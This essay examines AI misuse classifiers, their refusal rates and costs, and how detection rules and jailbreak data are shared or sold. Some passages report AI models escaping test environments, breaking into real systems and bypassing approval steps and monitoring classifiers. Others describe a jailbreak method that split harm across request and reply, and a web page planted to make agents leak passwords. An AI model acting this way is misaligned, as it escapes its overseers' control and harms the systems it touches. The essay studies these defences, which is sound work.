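
| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
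|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

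"Dual use" means useful to attackers and defenders alike.

Next, Anthropic uses the constitution to generate synthetic training data, which consists of exchanges between a user and an AI model, each labeled harmful or harmless. When its policy changes, the company can therefore update the classifier without waiting for real attacks. It did this in August. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught harmful requests and professional research with possible weapons uses. Synthetic examples have limits, however, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

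The January 2026 design uses the data to train two detectors. One is a separate language model, a version of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for this task. It judges the monitored model's reply together with the user's request. The 2025 version checked requests and replies separately, and testers got past it with exchanges in which neither the request nor the reply looked harmful alone.

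The other detector is a linear probe, which is much simpler. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

```
probability of harm = sigmoid(weights · activations + constant)
```

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Since the guarded model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma models would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter Gemma classifier would need about 8 billion.

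The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to classify a reply while it is still being written. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one then turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so that it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word couldn't cause a whole reply to be flagged.

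Anthropic then has to choose a threshold. In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a more cautious threshold with what it calls a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless.

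In deployment, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score is high enough, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, and the system combines the two raw scores:

```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

An oversensitive probe is acceptable because an exchange it flags gets a closer check instead of a refusal. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic. In a separate test, people made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack got detailed answers to all eight.

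The probe is the best argument I can see in Anthropic's documents for leaving this kind of monitoring to the vendor.

The probe needs the guarded model's activations, which for a closed model like Claude exist only on the servers that run it. A community project could write rules for Claude's inputs and outputs but could not build this probe. The probe is also useful alongside the Haiku classifier because the two tend to make different mistakes. Combining them stopped more attacks than combining two separate language models did.

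### Wrongful refusals and computing cost

The 2025 version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. For the January 2026 version, the company gives an added cost of about 1% and a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues also compared four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the older one:

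| Design | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and reply (older design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one when needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new system costs far less. Its improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% figure suggests, because the rebuilt older design refused only 0.073% of queries. The new system refused about a third fewer than that design, and slightly more than the two designs in between.

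Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that the system flagged. Almost all queries are presumably harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The figure isn't enough to calculate the precision, though.

An agent may call its model a hundred times during one task. At a rate of one refusal in 2,000 queries, about 5% of such tasks would hit at least one refusal if refusals were random. But refusals cluster in certain subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist will probably meet far more refusals than an accountant.

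Fable 5 has more safeguards and a more cautious threshold. At its launch in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company had chosen to block almost all biology queries so it could release the model sooner for everything else. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports one user's joke that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Some users also reported that sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

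Since then, Anthropic has mostly published percentage reductions in interventions. The August retraining cut biology interventions by about 85%. In September, Fable 5.1 brought about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2, in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. These percentages cover different subjects and products, so multiplying them together would not give a current error rate.

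Anthropic attributes the September improvement partly to a change of policy, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 mostly was not. That part of the improvement doesn't show that the classifier has become better at telling attacks from ordinary work.

### What vendors disclose

Anthropic's classifiers mainly guard a model against its own users, while other closed detectors, such as Google's Agent Platform Threat Detection, guard a company's agents against outsiders. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Google's Model Armor and Check Point's product (formerly Lakera Guard) are also sold to protect AI applications.

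Google's overview lists dozens of detectors by name, most with a short explanation. One reports commands that search for private keys or passwords. Another reports a program whose input comes from a remote machine, a common sign that an intruder has taken control. A third compares web addresses in an agent's commands with Google's Safe Browsing lists of dangerous sites. The list gives a customer a good idea of what the service is supposed to catch.

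Many of these detectors look much more like rules than classifiers, and Google's entry for a flaw in printing software uses the word "rule". Two of the detectors do use a trained model. Their entries describe the kind of script the model evaluates but give no threshold or error rate, so customers have to run these detectors and count the errors to find out how often they are wrong.

OpenAI's safeguards resemble Anthropic's in outline. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 documents, which describe a fast classifier that detects biology content and a more compute-intensive check for the content it detects. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks instead of a topic. These details help a customer guess which harmless work will attract attention, but not which requests the system will refuse.

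How a filter acts can matter as much as what it catches. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards could make it less effective on requests aimed at developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or the filter had interfered. Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The policy was in the model's system card, a long technical document, and the developer Simon Willison wrote that there was a "huge outcry" when people noticed it. Anthropic apologised and made the interventions visible.

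### Bianco's objection

A defender can edit an open rule that raises a false alarm, but a company that uses somebody else's model has to accept the filters that come with it. Bianco argued in August 2026 that this lack of control can help attackers.

Bianco starts from the premise that defenders normally have an advantage because they need to detect an intruder at only one step of an attack. Security teams increasingly use AI agents to investigate alerts. If the model's provider refuses a request during an investigation, the work slows or stops until a person steps in, which can give the attacker time to finish. Bianco also warns that an adversary might trigger refusals on purpose to derail an investigation.

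Security work seems especially prone to the problem, because the evidence of an attack often contains the attack itself. Bianco gives no figure for how often refusals disrupt investigations, so it's hard to tell how much harm they do. The same newsletter summarises a Talos test of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security tasks, in which higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses.

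Bianco proposes putting guardrails in the organisation's own software around the agent, where its security team can fit them to the threats it faces and temporarily lift a particular safeguard with proper authorisation. The objection therefore applies mainly to filters that a model provider imposes on its users. It applies much less to a service like Google's, which reports findings to the customer and lets the customer decide how to respond.

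### The vendors' reply

In its published categories, Anthropic classifies log analysis, threat hunting, incident response and even malware analysis as benign. The company considers it a mistake if Fable 5 blocks an investigator doing this work, but it expects such mistakes because the safety margin is designed to block some harmless requests.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system can pass it to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models so the work can continue. This partly answers Bianco's complaint, because a weaker model is better than none, but it doesn't help the users whose sessions stopped.

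The more substantial reply is that vendors can loosen safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones for users the company has approved. Security teams apply through its Cyber Verification Program and biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. By November the company had expanded both programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

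The vendor has a good reason to control who gets unfiltered access. As Anthropic points out, a penetration tester and a criminal may make exactly the same request and differ only in identity and authorisation. No classifier can determine those from the request. If any customer could switch the filter off, criminals would sign up and do so.

Vetted access suits a large security team that knows in advance what it will need, but it is much less useful to a small company that discovers an intruder and has never applied. The vendor also chooses the approved users and sets the limits on what they may do, whereas Bianco wants the organisation to set its own. The two positions are hard to reconcile for the most dangerous capabilities. For everyday investigation, which Anthropic already classes as benign, the disagreement is mostly about false positives, and better classifiers would resolve much of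 it.

### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson's article, conflates this pause with a separate decision in the same essay to delay training the next model by at least six weeks.

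Only three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 with safeguards it described as equal in strength to the previous model's. Equal strength was apparently sufficient for that release but isn't for the next. This makes sense if a missed attack does more harm when the model is more capable. The vendor then has to keep reducing the small share of harmful requests that its filter lets through just to hold the risk steady.

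The pause also shows how much Anthropic's business depends on these filters. Although the company has other safeguards, including the model's safety training, access controls and monitoring after the fact, it was unwilling to offer a more capable model to the public without better classifiers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

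Supporters of closed classifiers see this as accountability, since a vendor found its own product inadequate and held back launches until it could fix it. Sceptics can reply that Anthropic set the standard, assessed itself and will decide when it has passed. The passage Johnson quotes gives no threshold that an outsider could check, although Anthropic has given several outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

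Better misuse classifiers would not address everything that went wrong in 2026. Johnson recalls that over the summer, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems while pursuing a task. Nobody had asked them to do this, so a filter for harmful requests might not have flagged anything. Anthropic treats that risk separately, and Amodei said the company had also delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it found that the model could still sometimes bypass approval steps and the "auto-mode classifiers" meant to restrain it.

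## The case for limited sharing and open-weight classifiers

Lin publishes every ATR rule, while Anthropic keeps its classifiers' weights on its own servers. Defenders can avoid both extremes. A company that discovers an attack can warn only the defenders it trusts. A developer can release a classifier's weights and let each user write the policy the classifier applies. An organisation can also write its rules in a public format, using free public tools, and keep the rules private.

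### Deciding who may see a warning

Security teams often exchange indicators, which are specific traces of an attack, such as an internet address or the hash of a malicious file. An indicator works only until the attacker changes the address or the file, and publishing it warns the attacker. Sharing it privately can keep it useful for longer.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) tells recipients how far they may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, released the current version in August 2022, according to CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023), which comes from the US cybersecurity agency. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

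| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people at one meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose a security firm receives a TLP:AMBER warning about a web page whose hidden text makes AI agents send out passwords. The firm can tell its clients to block the page, but it can't put the address in an ATR rule without the sender's explicit permission, because ATR's rules are public.

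TLP relies on people keeping their word. FIRST did not design it to set rules for encrypting or handling information, so nothing technical stops a recipient from forwarding a TLP:RED message.

MISP, the platform that merged ATR's catalogue of threats in May, builds some of these limits into software. According to CIRCL's *MISP*, an author adding a record can keep it within their organisation, share it with their community (roughly, the organisations that share a MISP server), include connected communities as well, or share it with all communities. There are also sharing groups for particular sectors, such as finance. When one server copies a record to another, MISP can tighten the setting. A record meant for connected communities becomes "this community only" on the second server, which prevents it from being copied further.

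These circles can be large. According to CIRCL's *Introduction into Information Sharing using MISP for CSIRTs*, a presentation for incident response teams, CIRCL's biggest community has more than 1,500 organisations and 4,000 users. A group that size is probably fine for sharing an address that the attacker will soon abandon, but it would be a poor place to share a working jailbreak because so many people would have to keep it secret. For especially sensitive groups, CIRCL suggests considering a separate server to avoid accidental leaks, with people moving data across by hand if necessary.

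### Leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives makers of security software details of flaws in its products before it releases the monthly fixes, so that their antivirus programs and network detectors are ready in time. These details are more dangerous than indicators. The programme had around 100 partners in 2025, at least 19 of them Chinese, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Some of the shared material was proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it.

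In the summer of 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated whether a MAPP partner had leaked details of the flaws. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative thought such a leak was the most likely explanation. He said in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* that partners had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July.

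Nobody has publicly proved that there was a leak. When Microsoft restricted the programme, its spokesman, David Cuddy, would not discuss the investigation's findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause" (Claims Journal, *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*, 2025).

Microsoft had suspected leaks before. In its *MAPP Update* (2012), it named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security firm, after investigating a disclosure of confidential MAPP data. In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. The program has had only three known or suspected leaks in 17 years despite its size, but two of them may have contributed to enormous attacks, and there could be others that Microsoft never noticed.

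Better vetting would not have solved the whole problem, because even a partner that intended to keep Microsoft's secrets could face pressure from its own government. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies and researchers who find a vulnerability to report it to a government ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told reporters that Chinese MAPP members clearly "have to respond to incentives from the government".

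Microsoft responded by sharing less with some partners instead of closing the programme. Partners in countries with such reporting laws no longer get proof-of-concept code or advance notice. They get a general written description when the fix comes out. Microsoft also runs a lower tier, MAPP for Responders, for organisations that may not meet the main programme's criteria. Its members get no comparable early access, but they get a feed of malicious web addresses and hashes of genuine Microsoft files, which help them avoid false alarms.

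This is a sensible answer to the leak objection, but it means customers of the affected Chinese firms get protection later, even if those firms did nothing wrong.

MAPP's record is a stronger argument against sharing attacks than against sharing detection rules. If Microsoft had told nobody about the SharePoint flaws until the fix was ready, there would have been no notices to leak. Any leak from MAPP therefore leaves customers worse off than silence would have. A leaked detection rule mostly gives attackers what they could have read if the rule had been published, as ATR's rules are. The main danger is that defenders may keep relying on the rule without knowing that attackers have read it.

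### What AI developers share with each other

The closest equivalent among AI developers is an exchange run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as groups trying to gain access to a model; and dangerous capabilities.

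Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also lists nine permitted uses of the shared information. For example, a member may use it to improve its safeguards or its systems for detecting misuse, but only for safety and security. If Google sends OpenAI a collection of jailbreaks, OpenAI can test its classifiers on them but shouldn't use them for an unrelated product.

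Members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe any of them in enough detail for an outsider to judge how much the sharing has helped.

Six members are much easier to vet than 100, and they have a strong reason to keep one another's jailbreaks secret, since many of the same attacks might work on their own models. But this leaves out nearly everyone else. A bank that runs AI agents learns nothing directly, and neither does Lin, who could turn some of those jailbreaks into ATR rules. The bank benefits if its model provider improves a classifier, but it can't tell when this has happened.

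The Forum plans to extend the exchange on a trial basis, starting with other leading AI companies. It also wants to create tools too sensitive to publish, for use by the wider industry. These tools would help the bank more than adding members to the exchange would, but someone would first have to decide which banks may have them.

Some of the obstacles are legal. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Meserole also urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. That may well be faster, though the Forum runs one of the existing channels and so has a reason to prefer this approach.

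Companies could also use a private exchange to keep embarrassing failures from regulators. The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, so it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from any legal duty to report serious incidents. This separation works only if the duty exists and covers the incidents that matter.

### Classifiers that read the user's policy

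Limited sharing controls who receives information about an attack. Open-weight classifiers allow a different compromise, in which everyone gets the model but each user can keep their policy private.

Older open-weight classifiers give users less choice over what counts as harmful. Llama Guard, Meta's line of models, checks prompts and replies against a list of hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Users can leave out or reword a category in its instructions, but Meta trained it on examples labelled according to its own list, so a user with a very different idea of harm may have to retrain it. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) makes the same complaint about most such models and adds that no single list could be right. A passage about hacking can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental health site.

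OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and the content to judge, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. Developers can change the policy by editing its text, whereas a traditional classifier needs retraining because it learns only from labelled examples, not from the policy itself.

OpenAI had already built an internal version, Safety Reasoner. It trained that model by giving it policies to apply and rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. The public version is available with 20 billion or 120 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

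A company could try this on the password theft from the Quarry example. Its policy might forbid an agent from sending anything to an outside server after reading a password, except to log in to the company's web host. The company would give the model this policy and the session log. If the company later changed hosts, it would edit one sentence of the policy. This example is invented. OpenAI's own examples are about posts on a gaming forum and fake product reviews. Most of the models described below also come from content moderation, which means deciding what people may post or what a chatbot may reply, so anyone who wants to use them on tool calls should test them on that task first.

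The written reasoning is more useful than SnortML's bare score because it shows an analyst which part of the policy the model flagged the agent for breaking. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including rules that aren't in the policy, so an analyst should check it against the policy before relying on it.

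Reasoning also takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses fast classifiers to limit what Safety Reasoner reviews, but safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of the company's total computing power in some launches. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a reasoning model.

OpenAI kept its Safety Reasoner model private. On an internal test that required the right answer under several policies at once, it scored 52.2%, while the larger public model scored 46.3%. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* points out that the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own safety systems also remain private. Users therefore get a tool for applying policies, but not the policies that OpenAI has found to work.

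### ROOST and the 2026 releases

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) tries to fill that gap. It is a non-profit that launched in February 2025 with $28 million, and its founders include OpenAI, Google, Roblox and Discord. The two main programs it distributes are Osprey, a rules engine that companies use to detect abuse on their platforms, and Coop, a console where people review what the detectors have flagged. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey.

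ROOST also runs a community for open safety models, which began with gpt-oss-safeguard. Several of the models that joined in 2026 are much smaller and don't write out their reasoning, so they can check far more content for the same money:

| Model | Maker and release | What the user supplies | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, October 2025 | A written policy | A verdict with reasoning |
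| CoPE-B-A4B | Zentropi, May 2026 | A written policy, which can be long | A fast verdict |
| Shieldstral | Mistral, August 2026 | A yes-or-no question, with context | The probability of "yes" |
| PolicyLM | Musubi, 2026 | Category names and short rules | A probability for each category |

Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes a single model that supports both the old design, with a fixed list of harms, and the new one, in which users type their own.

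Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Mistral does not offer it as a hosted service, so users have to run it themselves, and the content they check need not leave their own machines. To train the model on the details of each policy, Mistral's researchers wrote sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one policy but not a very similar one. A classifier that had only learned what harmful text usually looks like would get many of these cases wrong.

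It's still unclear how closely these models follow a user's policy. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a model can score well on a benchmark because the judgement it learned in training happens to agree with the test's policy. Such a model may fail for a user whose policy is unusual. In ROOST's testing, Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with short ones.

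Small companies may not have anyone who can write a detailed policy. ROOST therefore hosts "policy packs", which are policies that anyone can reuse. ROOST (2026) mentions a set on teenagers' safety from OpenAI and one on terrorist and violent extremist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. A policy pack does for these classifiers roughly what a shared ruleset does for Sigma. However, the packs differ in structure, and there is no equivalent yet of Sigma's converter. ROOST advises users to check that a pack suits their setup.

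Attackers can download open weights and practise against them without anyone noticing. Supporters can reply that an attacker who has the weights still doesn't have each company's policy. Two companies can run the same copy of Shieldstral with different questions and thresholds, so an attack that gets past one may not get past the other.

The strength of this reply depends on Ponak's open question of how closely the model follows each policy. An attacker who has to guess the policy is at a real disadvantage if the model follows it closely, but if the model mostly falls back on what it learned in training, the attacker's copy will behave much like the defender's even if their policies differ. Better steerability would therefore make open-weight classifiers more secure as well as more useful.

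Many users also have no better option. Ponak says ROOST's model community exists partly for organisations that would otherwise run no safety model at all or pay for one they can't inspect. For an organisation with no classifier, one that attackers can study is probably still an improvement. Inspecting an open-weight model mostly means testing it, because reading billions of weights tells a person almost nothing. Users can test the model as much as they like and retrain it if they find a fault.

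### Private rules in a public format

Written rules allow the same split between public tools and private content. A company can write its own Sigma rules, translate them with the public converter and keep them private. It can still hire analysts who already know the syntax, and it can later publish a rule without converting it to a new format. ATR also allows private rules.

Some rules should stay private because they reveal sensitive information about their owner. For example, a company might let an AI agent read its payroll folder only in the last week of each month, and have a rule that raises an alert if the agent reads it at any other time. Anyone who read this rule would learn where the payroll data is and when an intruder could open it without triggering the alert. The rule would also be useless to other companies, whose folders and paydays are different.

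MISP's format goes further by storing the limits on sharing in the record itself. IETF's *MISP core format* (2025), a draft specification from the internet's main technical standards body, is public, so anyone can write software that reads MISP records. Every record must include a number representing one of the distribution settings, and the software must obey it. The same format can therefore carry both public and restricted warnings. Each record must also keep the name of the organisation that created it, even after others update it or pass it on. Like TLP, the format can't stop a person from copying a record by hand.

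A shared format is worth much less if nearly all companies keep their rules private. Each company would have to write its own rule for the same malicious skill, and nobody outside the company could find mistakes in it. Experience with MISP suggests that most organisations will use more shared data than they contribute. According to CIRCL, only about 30% of the organisations in its communities actively share data.

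CIRCL nevertheless advises against making members contribute. In its experience, some organisations respond to a minimum contribution requirement by sharing junk, while others lose access, possibly those that most need help. Passive members often start contributing, although it commonly takes more than two years. They can also help without revealing anything about their own systems, for instance by reporting false alarms caused by others' indicators. Having 30% of members contribute may be enough. If that figure holds for CIRCL's largest community, about 450 organisations there contribute, whereas ATR has one maintainer.

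A company can also publish a rule without the parts specific to its own systems. It could share a rule that detects `chattr -i`, the command in Verhoef's example, but leave out the exception for its own backup server. Other companies could then use the rule, and an intruder who read it would not learn which server the company's own version ignores.

Companies that sell detection have less reason to divide their rules this way, because their customers pay for the general part. Cisco Talos, for example, gives paying Snort subscribers new rules before it gives them to everyone else.

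## Who pays for detection and who benefits

Talos sells early access to its Snort rules because it needs to pay the people who write them. Once a rule is public, its author can't easily stop anyone from copying it, so it is hard to charge for. One company's use of a rule also leaves no less for others. Economists call something with both properties a public good. Public goods are prone to free-riding, which means benefiting from something without helping to pay for it.

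Suppose a detection rule costs $1,000 to write and is worth $50 to each of 100 firms. Its total value is $5,000, so it is worth writing. But a firm that writes it alone spends $1,000 on $50 worth of protection. If all 100 firms split the cost, each pays $10 and comes out $40 ahead. A firm does even better by refusing to pay if the other 99 go ahead, because it then gets the rule for free. If enough firms reason this way, nobody writes the rule.

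A vendor can recover the cost of writing a rule by keeping it private and selling copies. If the rule costs $1,000 to write and sells for $30 a copy, 34 customers cover the cost. If 60 firms buy it, the vendor makes an $800 profit and each customer is $20 ahead. The other 40 firms go without protection worth a total of $2,000 to them, although supplying them would cost the vendor almost nothing. They could all use the rule if it were free, but then it might never get written.

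Free-riding is less of a problem when one firm has much more at stake than the rest. A bank that stands to lose $5,000 from the attack will write the detection rule to protect itself, and may then publish it.

### One Snort rule in three tiers

In a March 2005 announcement, Snort's founder, Martin Roesch, complained that companies were reselling rules written by his firm, Sourcefire, without contributing to the cost. The announcement, quoted in full in *Rules licensing changes* (Evans, 2005), introduced a licence that restricted commercial redistribution but changed nothing for people who only ran Snort. Sourcefire also began selling subscriptions that delivered new rules five days early.

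Cisco later bought Sourcefire, and the five days became 30. Snort (2014) described three tiers:

- Subscribers get new rules at the same time as customers of Cisco's own intrusion prevention product. In 2014, they paid $29.99 a year per sensor for personal use or $399.99 for business use.
- Registered users pay nothing but must accept a licence agreement. They get new rules 30 days later.
- Anyone can download the community ruleset, which is a separate collection. Cisco builds it from users' submissions and releases it under a free-software licence.

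Snort's website still described these tiers in 2022, as quoted by Chapman (2022) in *Difference community/subscription rules*. Personal and business subscribers download the same file, according to bmeeks in *Some questions from a beginner*. Businesses pay 13 times as much because the rules are worth more to them, while the low personal price keeps the rules affordable for home users.

The release of one set of rules shows what subscribers pay for. In December 2019, Citrix disclosed a serious flaw in products that many companies use for remote access. Talos had rules for it by 24 December, according to a Talos blog post cited in *Citrix CVE-2019-19781* (Bevan, 2020). Three weeks later, Bevan, who looked after Snort sensors at a large organisation, couldn't find the rules and asked Snort's mailing list for help. The organisation had held 145 subscriptions, which would have cost about $58,000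 a year at the 2014 business price. But its reseller had gone out of business, a colleague had overlooked the renewal emails, and Cisco had moved the account to the registered tier.

Registered users could expect the rules around 23 January, but the hacking group APT41 began trying to exploit the flaw on 20 January, according to a report by the security company Mandiant, quoted in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*. A month's delay can remove much of a rule's value, which is why people will pay to avoid it. Charging this way is fairly generous of Cisco, since everyone who registers eventually gets the rule.

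Snort (2015) announced a "limited" ruleset that registered users would never receive, though Cisco said that the vast majority of its rules would still become free after 30 days. The limited rules mostly cover zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists. Cisco ships them in a protected format that even subscribers can't read. The company wanted to make subscriptions more valuable, because the release date had been essentially the only difference between the subscriber and registered tiers. The change cost subscribers nothing extra.

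Subscribers get alerts from the limited rules but can't check the logic behind them, much as with a closed classifier. Cisco evidently judged that customers would accept this for the most valuable rules in exchange for the protection.

Cisco gets some of the information behind its rules from Microsoft through MAPP, an early-warning programme. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Advisories* (2026) lists 16 Microsoft advisories for November 2026 in its index of matching Snort rules. Snort subscribers get any resulting rules a month before registered users do.

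### Free rules from companies that sell something else

Emerging Threats, which belongs to the security company Proofpoint, also has a free ruleset, ET Open, and a paid one, ET Pro, which requires a licence for every sensor. *Managing Rules*, part of the documentation for the network monitoring platform Security Onion, describes both as optimised for Suricata, an open-source alternative to Snort. The documentation mentions a 30-day delay for Snort's registered rules but none for ET Open.

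ET Pro has no cheap licence for home users, and its price is unclear. One participant in the forum thread *SNORT / Suricata Subscription cost* remembered it as almost $900 a year, while another, in *suricata/snort/etpro rules*, gave $2,369.99. Either price would put off most hobbyists, who have to use ET Open instead.

Companies sometimes release detection rules for free during an emergency. In December 2021, attackers began exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that a huge number of programs used. Emerging Threats released free rules for several stages of the attack and explained them in *log4shell detection*. A vendor that does this gains goodwill and publicity, and the rules also protect its customers' suppliers.

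In a 21 December update on Log4Shell, Cisco Talos (2021) listed 37 Snort rules, one revised ClamAV signature and one new ClamAV signature. ClamAV's users pay nothing for signatures and don't have to wait for them. Cisco can afford this because Talos already studies the same threats for products that Cisco sells, so a ClamAV signature costs it much less than it would cost a separate charity. However, ClamAV's users depend on Cisco continuing to find this worthwhile.

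### Sigma's volunteers

Volunteers write many of Sigma's rules, and SigmaHQ has no paid tier with earlier access. The Detection Rule License lets anyone use, change or sell the rules if they keep the author's name and show it in the alerts that the rules produce. A log product has to store the name separately, because a converted query like Verhoef's contains only the tests. Authors gain reputation from this credit, which can help them find work in security.

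People have written many detection rules to build their reputations. But of the rules that *Sigma-Hunter* used, only 433, or about 12%, were in the emerging-threats category, while 3,072 were generic. One possible reason is that a generic rule brings its author credit for years, whereas a rule for one attack campaign is soon obsolete.

Shared rules also have gaps. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* cites an earlier study in which only 60 of 193 MITRE ATT&CK attack patterns had a matching Sigma rule. Free-riding would produce this kind of shortage, but some of the patterns without rules may leave no trace in ordinary logs, and more money would not help with those.

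### VirusTotal's contribution requirement

VirusTotal runs each uploaded file through scanners from many antivirus companies and shows their verdicts. It stores the verdicts on its own servers, so it can cut off free-riders, which Sigma's volunteers can't do.

By 2016, a growing number of security start-ups were using VirusTotal's data without giving anything back, according to The Register's *Infosec freeloaders not welcome as malware silo VirusTotal gets tough* (2016). Raimund Genes of Trend Micro, which had contributed for years, called this "just taking" and said that some newcomers advertised their products as needing no malware patterns while relying on their competitors' patterns.

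VirusTotal announced in *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) that scanning companies could receive antivirus results through its API only if they added their own scanners to its public site. New scanners also needed a certification or independent test results. This quality requirement partly answers CIRCL's objection that some organisations respond to compulsory sharing by sharing junk.

The policy persuaded at least some companies to join. CrowdStrike and Invincea, which make machine-learning scanners, added their engines about three months later, according to Softpedia's *VirusTotal adds support for CrowdStrike and Invincea scanners*. But a contribution requirement puts no pressure on a company that doesn't need what the others contribute. Palo Alto Networks told customers that the change didn't affect them, since it used VirusTotal only as one source of files and reached its own verdicts.

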